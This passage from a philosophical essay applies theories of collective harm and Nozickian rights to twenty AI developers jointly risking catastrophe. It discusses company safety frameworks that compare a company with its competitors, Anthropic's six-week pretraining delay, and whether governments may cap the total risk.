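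Parfit had to say which acts belong to the set that together harms the victim. The victim would also have lived if both assassins and the dancer Fred Astaire had behaved differently, but Astaire is innocent. Parfit therefore picked out the smallest group whose restraint would have left the victim better off. This gives the right result for the two assassins. When all twenty AI developers release, any six of them qualify as the smallest group, because fourteen releases are harmless. Every company belongs to thousands of these groups and nothing singles out one group, so it is unclear which six together did the harm. Parfit later withdrew a more detailed version of his principle after another philosopher criticised it.

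In *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, Petersson (2018) argues that the set usually makes no difference either. In his example, a journal rejects a paper if either of its two reviewers recommends rejection, and both do. By Parfit's principle, the reviewers together harm the author, who would have been better off if neither had recommended rejection. But the reviewers decided independently. If they had not *both* recommended rejection, one of them still would have, and the journal would still have rejected the paper. Similarly, if six particular AI companies had not all released their systems, five of them most likely would have, and the collapse would have followed anyway.

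Petersson thinks the word "together" misleads people because it suggests coordination. Two accomplices make a difference as a pair if each would have stayed at home without the other. AI companies are somewhere between reviewers and accomplices, since they decide separately but watch one another closely. In Gan's model, for example, when one company slows down, its rivals also slow down, but by less. If one company's restraint would have led five others to hold back, the six make a difference as a group, but so does the first company on its own. Parfit's principle is then unnecessary, because that company's release was decisive.

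In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky asks why an act that makes no difference should count as part of the set of acts that together cause harm. She imagines a group pushing a car up a hill. One adult, whom she calls Small, has the muscles of a two-year-old, and his pushing neither moves the car nor makes the work easier for anyone else. It would be odd to say he must push to do his share, because his pushing is not a share of anything. Nefsky calls this the *superfluity problem*. It affects every theory on which people should do their part even though their part makes no difference, including non-consequentialist theories.

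One attempt to avoid the problem relies on shared intentions. The philosopher Christopher Kutz holds that people who intentionally take part in a joint project are all responsible for what the group does, however little difference each of them makes. *who is responsible* sets out a strict position of this sort, on which a million people who knowingly act together to cause a death are each guilty of murder, even if each drops only a grain of sand. But competing AI companies have no joint project of causing a collapse, and each would probably be glad if the others stopped. Kutz recognises that much environmental damage is "unstructured" in the same way, because drivers do not intend to take part in a joint project when they drive.

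*Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects Parfit's view that an act's wrongness depends directly on what the agent's group does. It suggests that in these cases the agents' intentions determine who acts permissibly. This view would condemn a company that wanted society to collapse, but it seems to give much weaker grounds for condemning twenty companies that merely foresee a collapse and release their systems for profit.

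Parfit's principle is only partly individualist. Under it, a particular company acts wrongly because of what a set of companies did. A strict follower of Nozick would want to know what that company itself did to a particular victim.

### Contributing to what actually happened

Barry and Øverland try to answer that question by looking at causes. They first consider Richard Wright's legal theory that an act causes an outcome if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Tom's load qualifies because it and 39 others were enough to drown Robinson, but those 39 alone were not. For the same reason, all twenty AI companies would count as causes of the collapse.

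They think this theory counts too many acts as causes. Bill and Ben each throw a rock at a window. Bill's rock shatters it, and Ben's flies through the hole a moment later without touching the glass. Ben's throw is also part of a set of acts sufficient to break the window, so the theory counts it as a cause, even though it does not help to break the window.

Barry and Øverland instead look at how the drowning physically happened. If the neighbours shovelled in their waste one after another, the first forty drowned Robinson and the last eleven did not. If they all shovelled at once, all fifty-one drowned him, each contributing about 78% of a load. But Tom has to decide what to do before this analysis is available, so his reason not to shovel depends on how bad the outcome would be and how likely his act is to be among those that cause it.

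This can give a very different result from Kagan's approach. Suppose the developers release their systems one at a time, and the first fifteen releases cause the collapse. The table shows the two probabilities for a developer that goes ahead.

| What the developer knows | Chance of being decisive | Chance of being among the fifteen |
|---|---|---|
| Each rival has a 70% chance of releasing, in random order | 19% | 45% |
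| All nineteen rivals will release, in random order | 0 | 75% |
| All nineteen rivals will release first | 0 | 0 |

On Kagan's approach, a company that knows its rivals' plans but not its own place in the order has no reason to hold back, while on Barry and Øverland's approach it has a very strong reason to do so.

*Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019) raises difficulties for the proposal. First, the proposal gives no reason for restraint to people who know they will act too late to be part of the cause, such as the last seventeen of Kagan's 67 customers. An AI company could exploit this by letting fifteen others go first. Second, the benefits of an act may easily outweigh a small probability of contributing to harm.

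The third is that it remains unclear why contributing is wrong if the harm would have happened anyway. Barry and Øverland might reply that Tom changes exactly how and when Robinson dies, perhaps making him die a few minutes sooner. The paper grants that this could matter in Tom's case, but not in the case of Mary, who drives her SUV around the desert for fun. At most, her exhaust makes a drought hotter by a tiny fraction of a degree and many people imperceptibly thirstier.

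An AI company that makes one of fifteen fatal contributions is more like Tom than Mary. A follower of Nozick also has an answer that is unavailable to someone who considers only whether people are made worse off. If Tom's waste helped push the water over Robinson's head, Tom affected Robinson's body in a way that only Robinson could permit, whatever the other fifty people did. This proposal therefore fits a theory of boundaries better than the other proposals for accumulative harm. It does not require the companies to act as one agent, and what they know of one another's plans affects only how strong their reason for restraint is.

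In Barry and Øverland's clearest cases of doing harm, an unbroken chain of events leads from an act to an injury, as when a driver hits a pedestrian and breaks his leg. Such a chain is much harder to trace in Kasirzadeh's scenario, because damage builds up for years before a cyberattack triggers the collapse. A company whose product made people distrust one another did not touch anyone's body, and someone else carried out the attack. A theory could treat weakening society as a boundary crossing, but the same would then have to apply to a newspaper that undermines trust in government, or a manufacturer that puts its competitors' employees out of work.

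### Blaming the group

Suppose ten soldiers in a firing squad execute an innocent man. Nine bullets would also have killed him, so each soldier can say that his own shot made no difference. One response is that no soldier violated an obligation, but the squad did. On this view, the squad is itself an agent, and it could have spared the man even though no soldier could have done so alone.

Collins argues in *Duties of Group Agents and Group Members* that such an agent must have its own decision-making procedure, which takes in beliefs and goals, keeps them reasonably consistent over time, and gives members roles in carrying out the group's decisions. Many companies have such a procedure, but twenty competing companies would share one only if they created a body with the power to decide which of them may release what. So even if this answer is right about firing squads, it does not apply to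 the AI industry as the example describes it.

In another paper, Collins argues that large groups that are not agents, such as "carbon emitters", can have abilities but cannot have obligations. If the same is true of the developers, they could together prevent the collapse without having a joint obligation to do so. But she limits the claim to large groups, so it may not apply to a group of only twenty companies.

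*Distributing Collective Obligation* is more permissive. It argues that an unorganised group can have an obligation if each member has a duty to be ready to do its part, and if this readiness makes it likely enough that the group will act. Twenty companies might meet these conditions if each had a duty to stop once enough others did, and if their readiness made it likely enough that they would stop together. Companies competing for large profits may well fail the second condition. The argument also assumes that each company already has a duty, so it doesn't help someone who thinks the companies have none.

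The idea that a group can do wrong when no member does is also the least individualist of the answers. Nozick claims that a group has no rights beyond those its members already hold, and someone who accepts this will find it hard to believe that a group can be guilty when none of its members is. The idea would also give the victims little comfort, since a loose group of rivals has nobody who can answer for it.

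Collins argues that even when a properly organised group (a group agent) fails in its duty, at least one member has failed in a duty too. For example, if her university ought to sell its investments in fossil fuels, she ought to use her position there to push it to do so, even though her contract doesn't mention this. Members can fail through negligence or malice, and the people who set up the group can fail by not providing safeguards against such members. Someone can also fail without being to blame, by acting on a reasonable but false belief.

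Each AI developer is itself a group, so if a company violates people's rights by releasing a dangerous system, then on Collins's view someone in it, perhaps an executive or a founder, also failed to do what she should have done. But her argument assumes that the group had a duty, so it cannot establish that the company had one.

### A duty to organise

Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, asks what people ought to do before the harm occurs. A harm is *essentially aggregative* when it results from many acts that nobody intentionally coordinates and is worse than the sum of the wrongful harms attributable to each act separately. Her examples include climate change, gentrification and excessive risk in financial markets. Some of these harms have a threshold, some change significantly only when the total changes by a large amount, and some need several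 different ingredients. Kasirzadeh's collapse, which combines falsehoods, unemployment and cyberattacks, seems to be of the last kind.

Kahn argues for duties that nobody could reasonably reject, given that some people will not comply. The main one is a duty to *collectivise*, which means working with others to create or reform an institution that can prevent the harm. People might do this by joining a political party, petitioning a government or founding a new organisation. She prefers government rules to individual restraint because a government can share the burdens more fairly, bind everyone to one plan and reassure each person that others will comply.

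Building an institution takes time, so Kahn adds a temporary duty of restraint when serious harm is imminent. She bases it on a later proposal by Nefsky, who tries to show that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. On this view, people have reason to avoid an act that could be part of the cause of a harm, as long as it is still "up in the air" whether the harm will occur and a lack of restraint could be part of the reason it does.

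Kahn compares this with a rule based on Parfit's smallest group. In her example, a poisonous gas forms when three chemicals mix in a lake. Twenty people release the first chemical, thirty the second and forty the third. Under Parfit's rule, only the first twenty have to stop. If even one of them doesn't, the gas still forms, and it seems unfair to put the whole burden on them when the other seventy contribute in much the same way.

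In the AI example, a rule based on the smallest group would require six of the twenty companies to hold back. If one of them broke the rule, there would be fifteen releases and society would collapse. Nefsky's version requires all twenty to hold back, so up to fourteen could break the rule without causing a collapse. That is much safer, but it requires more companies to give up their releases than necessary. Nefsky's version also requires nothing of the companies once the collapse is inevitable.

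The duty to organise applies whether or not a company's own release would be decisive. A company that is sure its nineteen rivals will go ahead can still propose a common limit, and the proposal may change what they do. Twenty companies can identify and talk to one another far more easily than billions of drivers. The duty can apply before the companies form a single agent, because its purpose is to create one or to get an existing government to act. But the companies do need to know roughly what danger they are creating together, and some may sincerely deny that there is any.

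Nefsky's superfluity problem could arise again here, because one company's efforts to organise the others might be as useless as Small's pushing. Kahn would reply that the duty is to take suitable steps and respond to what others do, so a company that tries and fails has not violated it. She leaves open whether the duty falls on those who contribute to the harm, those who benefit from it, those best able to organise, or everybody. AI developers would belong to all of these groups.

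Kahn assigns duties to individual agents, so in that sense her answer is individualist. But the duty she has in mind is to help build an institution, which is different from a duty to leave other people's bodies and property alone, and Nozick's theory contains nothing like it. Kahn explicitly disagrees with him about whether organising social life by coercion can be permissible. A developer that ignored this duty would be doing wrong, and people who died in the collapse could have complained that it did nothing to protect them, but not, on that ground alone, that it had crossed their boundaries.

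## Is a developer excused if others would create the risk anyway?

A company that neither holds back nor tries to organise its industry usually says that its rivals would go ahead even if it stopped. That can mean three different things.

- The company's contribution changes nothing, because the danger would be just as great without it.
- The company's participation makes the total risk lower than it would otherwise be.
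- The company takes at least as much care as its rivals, and nobody can fairly ask for more.

A company could be right about one of these claims and wrong about the others, and someone who believes in rights would need to answer each one differently.

### What companies have written about their rivals

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks for handling dangerous AI capabilities. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, found that at least six assessed their own risk partly by comparing their models with competitors' models.

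OpenAI introduced its clause in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. If another company develops or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that the other company has done so, and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to announce the change, stay more protective than the other company, and share information showing that it is more protective.

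Under Meta's definition, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this has the strange result that if Meta and a rival both had models that could help a terrorist build the same weapon, neither model would count as critical, because the terrorist could use the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

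In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024 it allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, reasoning that its own addition to the risk would be small. In that case it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

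Anthropic then rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In version 3.0 (2026), it dropped its general commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It attributed the change to a collective action problem, since the overall risk depends on many companies. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

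Anthropic may still argue that its own risks are relatively low given the risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose. If it relies on this argument and believes the industry-wide risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and a separate trust that helps govern the company must both approve.

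An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The current version defines a "highly capable" model as one that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that marks a dramatic acceleration of AI progress through automated research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
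| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good overall |
| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these covers the case that matters most for the twenty developers, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic has not committed to delaying in that case.

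Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the newest, took effect in July. It keeps all three commitments and also states that Anthropic may hold back in other circumstances and would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. When Anthropic (2026) first added language of this kind in April, it described the change as clarifying a freedom the company already had, but that freedom does not oblige it to pause.

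These commitments may soon matter in practice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a share-offering document on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research. It based this on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

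### "Our contribution changes nothing"

Suppose a company is about to release a system with a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it withdraws, a competitor will hire its engineers, buy its chips and release an equivalent system. Everyone's chance of dying is the same either way. This differs from overdetermination, where all the contributions happen, because here the substitute appears only if the company withdraws.

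Whether the company crosses anyone's boundary depends on what counts as a crossing. If a crossing means making someone worse off than she would otherwise have been, the company crosses nobody's boundary, even if its system kills everyone. If a crossing means doing something to a person that only she may permit, the company crosses the boundary of everyone its system kills, whatever the competitor would have done.

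Nozick's examples fit the second meaning much better. Someone who parks in a neighbour's driveway needs permission even if another driver would have taken the space a minute later. If a thief steals an unlocked bicycle, the owner can demand it back even if someone else would have stolen it within the hour.

The same distinction applies to probabilities before a catastrophe. The company's release does not change the probability that a given person dies, but it raises the probability that this company's system kills her from zero to about 0.5%. A theory about what each agent may do to each person should use the second probability. If the theory has a risk threshold, the threshold can be applied to that probability regardless of who would otherwise take the company's place.

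Nozick's rule on compensation, however, uses the other baseline, because it requires a company to leave the victim no worse off than she would have been without its act. Without this company's act, a substitute would have endangered her just as much, so the company owes her nothing. A company with a ready substitute could cross everyone's boundaries without paying anyone, and if every company had a substitute, none of them would owe anything. To avoid this, a follower of Nozick would have to measure the loss against a world in which nobody endangers the victim, or prohibit the act instead of allowing it with compensation.

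In the earlier example of the worker at five asbestos mines, each mine's operator can say that its own precautions would not have saved him. Williams and colleagues report that courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable. They think AI companies run a similar legal risk, particularly if a company adopts a safeguard and later drops it because a competitor has none. A company that once guarded against a danger cannot easily claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

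The factual claim is also hard to establish. A company that wants to relax its safeguards because a rival has done so must find out what the rival's model can do and how well the rival protects it, and show that its own change would not add to the total risk. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had passed a danger threshold, and companies know much less about one another's models than about their own. Rivals may exaggerate what their systems can do and keep some safeguards secret. A company under commercial pressure also has a motive to overrate its own precautions and underrate everyone else's.

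Some harms also grow with the number of people exposed. Williams and colleagues mention chatbots that give bad medical advice, worsen psychosis or help people attempt suicide. A second chatbot with the same fault may reach people who never used the first. If so, the company that relaxes its safeguards adds victims, and it cannot say they would have been harmed anyway.

Anthropic can't control the risk from OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI could say the same of Anthropic's. Each of twenty companies could apply Anthropic's word "unavoidably" to the risk from the other nineteen, although the twenty together could avoid all of it. Even one company can avoid some of its rivals' risk to the extent that its restraint slows them, as it does in Gan's model, because they then don't fully replace what it gives up.

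Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a related argument about countries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". This resembles the replaceability argument but also assumes that the replacement would be worse. If so, the company does more than leave the total risk unchanged.

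### "Our taking part lowers the total"

Anthropic's main defence is of this more ambitious kind. It argues in its policy that if one developer paused to improve safety while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough that it wants to prepare.

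Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, applies the argument to Anthropic's whole existence. He says he helped found the company because he believed its existence could lower the overall risk from AI, partly through a "Race to the Top" in which other companies copy its safety techniques and compete with it for staff who care about responsible conduct. When recruits join because of a good practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have told them.

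He also admits that a leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, but that its lead also speeds up the whole field.

A new developer's effect on its rivals could raise or lower the total risk. In the earlier example, a twentieth developer made its rivals careless and so raised the total risk from 9.1% to 10.4%. If it instead published safety research that lowered each rival's risk from 0.5% to 0.4%, the total would fall to 7.8%, although the newcomer's own system would be equally dangerous in both cases.

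Amodei's evidence for the better outcome is mostly his experience of recruitment, which shows that rivals notice what Anthropic does, but not how much safer they became or whether this outweighed the extra speed. The comparison with a world without Anthropic is also rather generous to the company, because it could exist, do safety research and campaign for regulation without building some of the most powerful models in the world. To justify building them, it has to show that building them lowers the risk more than that alternative would. Amodei says that the Race to the Top works less powerfully for a company that is not in the lead, but that it still works to some extent.

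Suppose he is right about all of this, and the newcomer does reduce the total risk from 9.1% to 7.8%. A consequentialist would welcome this, but Nozick might not. He rejected the view that we should minimise rights violations, which he called "utilitarianism of rights". He held instead that rights are side constraints, which forbid violating a person's rights even to reduce the total number of violations. If imposing a 0.5% risk of death on everyone violates their rights, then on his view a fall in the total risk does not make it permissible.

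Suppose a motorist joins an illegal street race through a town because he knows the other drivers will go more slowly if he is in front. He may well save lives. But if he runs over a child, he can't tell her parents that he did nothing wrong because two children would probably have died if he hadn't raced.

In Nozick's example of the mob, the authorities would sacrifice an innocent man for others, and the motorist kills one child while saving others. But if the new AI developer lowers everybody's chance of dying, it sacrifices nobody, because the people it endangers are the same people it protects. Nozick's reason for side constraints, that people lead separate lives, is much weaker when each person gains.

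A closer comparison is a surgeon who finds an accident victim unconscious. An operation carries a 0.5% risk of death, but without it the risk is much higher. The surgeon may operate because the patient cannot answer and would presumably agree. If the patient is awake and refuses, though, the surgeon must not operate, even if the refusal is foolish. Many of the people AI developers endanger can say whether they consent, and some have refused.

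A defender of the newcomer can reasonably reply that a patient who refuses surgery risks only her own life, while a person who vetoed the careful developer would leave everyone else in greater danger. Asking eight billion people for consent would also be impossible. But this reply rests on what would be best for people, or what most of them would want. Nozick required actual consent, so he could not accept it without changing his theory.

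Other theories of rights can more easily accept the defence that a company lowers everyone's risk of death by building its own systems. McCarthy and Sobel both allow an act that infringes rights if it does enough good, and lowering everyone's risk of death is a very strong justification. The exception that Nozick left open for catastrophes might also permit it. On either view, the company would be permitted to build its systems only if doing so actually lowered the risk. A sincere belief that it did would not be enough, although a reasonable mistake might reduce the company's blame.

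Any developer can easily believe that it is more careful than the others and that its entry will restrain them. If twenty companies entered the industry to restrain one another, and none turned out to be more careful than the rest, their entry would restrain no one and the total risk would be 9.5%.

### "We are as careful as our rivals"

The clauses that compare safeguards work in different directions. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors applies only when they can already make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and its promise to adopt better precautions can only raise its standards. OpenAI's clause applies when another company is less careful, and lets OpenAI relax its own safeguards part of the way towards that company's level.

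Under a rule of the second kind, the least careful company can set the standard for the rest. Take the twenty developers again, each with a 0.5% risk, and suppose one abandons most of its precautions, raising its risk to 2%. The total risk goes from 9.5% to 10.9%. If the other nineteen then relax their precautions until their risks are 1.9% each, the total rises to about 32%, even though each of them is still more careful than the first company.

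OpenAI's other condition, that relaxing must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, should prevent this. But each of the nineteen companies adds only 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points, and Williams and colleagues point out that a company must first decide how large an increase counts as "meaningful". They call the sudden version of this process a race to the bottom and compare the slow version to a frog in gradually heating water.

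Even if the total risk did not rise, comparing a developer with its competitors would not show whether it had respected people's rights. On a theory of individual rights, each developer owes each person a duty not to endanger her beyond whatever level the theory permits. If that level is 1%, a developer with a risk of 1.9% violates her right, even if another developer's risk is 2%. Similarly, a burglar who takes less than other burglars still has to return what he took. The comparison could also be unfair to a developer, since one with a risk of 0.1% might violate no one's rights and still be the least careful company in its industry.

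Some safety rules do rely on comparisons. European transport regulation has a principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This principle resembles Anthropic's promise to keep up with good competitors, and it makes sense if the existing systems are acceptable. But Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline reduce its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

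A company might say that it is unfair for it alone to bear the costs of caution. That may well be true, but its complaint is against its competitors, or against a government that has failed to regulate them. The people living with the risk did not create the competition, and most of them don't profit from it. Commercial pressure could at most be an *excuse*, which reduces the blame for a wrongful act without making the act right. It is a fairly weak excuse here, because a company that resists the pressure usually loses money, and people who plead duress normally have to show that they faced something much worse.

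Williams and colleagues recommend that nobody accept these clauses as best practice without much more analysis and public discussion. They do not ask companies to ignore their competitors altogether, and they leave proposals for companies and governments to later briefs. Their objections mostly concern whether the clauses would increase total risk. A believer in rights has another objection, which would remain even if companies could measure total risk perfectly.

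### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining* its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. He said the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The delay is mainly meant to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it. No accident or security breach prompted the decision. Amodei also said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

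The reason he gave does not depend on competitors. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and it waited, although no rival had promised to do the same. A person who accepts a side constraint would reason much more like this than like anything in the appendix on competitors.

The delay may nevertheless barely change when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. One might conclude that if stopping for six weeks achieves so little, continuing could not have been a serious wrong.

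This inference has two problems. Anthropic postponed one training run while its other research continued, so the estimate does not tell us what would happen if the company closed its laboratories. The effect also depends heavily on which activity a company gives up. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if the company did this throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. A two-week wait repeated for each model would therefore have a much larger effect than a single six-week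 delay.

The estimate also measures time, but Amodei delayed the training run mainly to improve safety. If better security prevents someone from stealing the model, the delay has lowered the risk even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later than they would have otherwise. A delay that improved neither security nor alignment would have been nearly useless, even if it had postponed those capabilities by a year.

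But suppose that a company could postpone a catastrophe by only three days, even by closing down completely. If harming people means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, continuing would do each person only a small harm, by depriving them of the three days that closing would have given them. An aggregating consequentialist might still take this very seriously, because three days for each of eight billion people comes to about 66 million years of life. Someone who considers each person's claim separately would find only a three-day loss for each of them.

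Under the baseline that measures what the company does to people, the company can commit a serious wrong even if stopping would have little effect. Suppose the admirer who follows the hitman in the earlier example would wait three days before shooting anyone the hitman spared. If the hitman stayed home, his victim would live only three more days, but if he shoots her, we accuse him of killing her, not of taking three days from her. The fact that the admirer would have shot her later counts against the admirer and doesn't excuse the hitman. Likewise, if an AI company's system killed people, the company would have killed them, however soon a competitor's system would have done so.

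The small effect matters to a company that is acting within its rights. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had no duty to wait, it could reasonably ask whether two or three days were worth losing so much of its position, or whether the same sacrifice could do more good elsewhere. But if continuing would have violated people's rights, Anthropic's losses from stopping would be irrelevant, just as the expense of stopping is irrelevant when a factory owner is poisoning a river.

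Lifland's conclusion is almost the opposite of an excuse for developers. The AI Futures Project thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, which one company, or even one country, probably can't achieve alone. It therefore recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first, but he too wants legislation to slow the whole industry.

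Many employees agree that their companies need outside help. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development everywhere at once.

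## May people forbid the total if they may not forbid any single part?

Those employees were asking a government to help with something no company can do alone. Most people assume that a government may limit a danger that many companies create together, as it does with pollution. In Nozick's theory, a government may do so only if the individuals who set it up already had that right, and he argued that they did not.

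### The argument about independents

His example concerns the independents, who judge and punish wrongdoers for themselves. If one of them identifies culprits by reading tea leaves, anyone may stop him in self-defence. Nozick then imagines many independents, none of whom frightens people by himself. With one step (the fourth) taken from his earlier discussion of risk, his argument runs as follows:

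1. No single independent is dangerous enough for others to forbid what he does.
2. The independents' risks add up to a danger for everyone.
3. Other people are therefore entitled to band together and prohibit the whole collection of activities.
4. Prohibiting every one of the activities would be needlessly strict, so somebody has to choose which may continue.
5. An association has only the rights that its members have transferred to it.
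6. No individual has a right to choose which of the others may continue.
7. So no association, however powerful, has that right.

The fifth step is *decomposability*, the claim that a group's rights are only the sum of the rights its members hold as individuals. Members may still do things together that none of them may do alone. Suppose one farmer owns the gate at the north end of a lane and another owns the gate at the south end. Each may lock his own gate, so together they may close both ends of the lane. But they don't gain a right over a third farmer's gate by outnumbering him.

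Nozick considers whether a majority could gain a power that no individual had if people held rights of the form "you may do this provided 51 percent of the others agree". He replies, without argument, that nobody's rights have this form. A believer in democracy might disagree, but it is hard to say where such a right would come from in a state of nature.

The third step is hard to reconcile with the seventh. If people may prohibit the whole collection, it is odd that they may not prohibit only part of it, which is milder. Someone who may keep everybody out of a field may also let two people in. One could read the third step as a right to stop either all the independents or none, but then the association would have to stop more of them than necessary because it had no right to stop only some.

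It is also unclear where the right to prohibit the whole collection comes from. Decomposability implies that individuals already held it, but according to the first step, no individual may forbid any of the acts. Rabinowitz's thesis suggests that each person's right to a limit on her total exposure, discussed earlier, could come with a right to publish and enforce a rule that keeps others within that limit. Since each person would hold this right alone, and her rule would protect only her, the group would have no right that its members lacked. In an article published the year before, Rabinowitz had thought that decomposability ruled out such a right, because no one acting alone could be entitled to make laws for others.

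The right conflicts with another commitment, which Rabinowitz calls the *independence principle*. This principle permits force against a person's act only if the act is serious enough apart from what others are independently doing. Rabinowitz plausibly thinks Nozick relies on the principle, though Nozick never states it. Without it, people might be allowed to stop an independent even though he is harmless alone.

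However, giving each person this right would not determine which acts must stop. If eight billion people could each publish a rule about AI, one person's rule might allow only developers A and B to continue, while her neighbour's allowed only C and D. A developer who wanted to obey every rule would have to stop. People would need a single rule and somebody with the authority to write it.

### Twenty developers under a 1% cap

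Suppose everyone accepts a limit of 1% on the total risk, and each of the twenty developers has an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Two developers create a total risk of just under 1%, but a third would raise it to about 1.5%. So two may continue and eighteen must stop. There are 190 possible pairs, and because the systems are equally dangerous, their risks give no reason to choose one pair over another.

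A lottery would choose impartially, but the eighteen losers could still ask who had the right to make them take part. Each would have to give up something that nobody may forbid, according to Nozick's first step. Choosing the two most valuable systems would raise the same objection, and people would also have to agree on how to measure value.

The developers could instead arrange a lottery among themselves. Nozick has no objection to this, and suggests that the independents might use a random procedure to hand out a limited number of permits, which the holders could perhaps sell. Even a minimal state could enforce such a contract, but it could not make the developers sign, and each has a reason to stay out. A developer that joins the lottery has a one-in-ten chance of being allowed to release its system, while one that stays out can release it for certain.

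Nozick expects the people who sign such an agreement to leave a safety margin. If nineteen developers sign and allow only one release among themselves, the twentieth can release its own system and the total risk will still be just under 1%. If they allow two, the twentieth developer's release brings the total to 1.5%. But Nozick asks on what grounds anyone could then prohibit that release in particular, since the other two systems are just as dangerous. If all twenty developers reason this way, nobody signs and the total risk is 9.5%.

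Sharing the reduction equally doesn't remove the temptation. To keep the total at 1%, each of the twenty developers would have to cut its risk from 0.5% to about 0.05%. The table shows what happens if some refuse and stay at 0.5%.

| Developers that refuse | Total risk if the others stay at 0.05% | Risk each of the others must reach to keep the total at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.050% |
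| One | 1.4% | 0.027% |
| Two | 1.9% | 0.00014% |
| Three | 2.3% | Impossible |

The table also shows a difference between AI developers and the people Nozick had in mind. He argued that a contract that needs nearly everyone to join will work whether or not any particular person does, which is true of a million drivers. With twenty developers, one refusal makes a noticeable difference. They could therefore sign a contract that takes effect only if all twenty join. If one refused, the contract would fail and the 9.5% risk would return, threatening that developer's own staff and owners too.

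Rabinowitz mentions conditional agreements of this kind in a footnote, as a reply that Nozick might give to a similar problem about raising money. He objects that they would be very expensive to arrange among many people, but twenty companies is not many. Requiring unanimity creates a more serious difficulty because it gives every company a veto. One company might demand a guaranteed permit in return for signing, and another might refuse because it sincerely thinks the danger is imaginary. A twenty-first company, founded a year later, would not have signed the agreement.

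### The principle of fairness

If the developers can't all agree, those that do might claim a right to bind the rest. The *principle of fairness*, from Hart and the political philosopher John Rawls, would support this claim. Under this principle, when people restrain themselves by following the rules of a just and mutually beneficial scheme, those who benefit owe them similar restraint. If nineteen developers cut their risks, people at the twentieth are also less likely to die, so the twentieth should cut its risks too.

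Nozick saw that this principle would solve the selection problem if the people who followed the rules could also enforce them, because a group could then agree on how to choose who may continue and impose the result on outsiders. He also saw that this would refute decomposability, since the group would have gained a right over outsiders that none of its members had. He therefore tried to show both that people have no right to enforce some obligations and that the principle is false.

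Hart argued that if someone owes you an action, you may force him to perform it. Nozick gives examples in which an obligation brings no new right to enforce it. If you promise me that you won't murder somebody, you acquire an obligation to me, but I don't gain a right to stop you by force, because I already had one. Or you might refuse to promise me anything until I promise never to use force. These examples leave open whether people may use force when the person who breaks an obligation is endangering lives.

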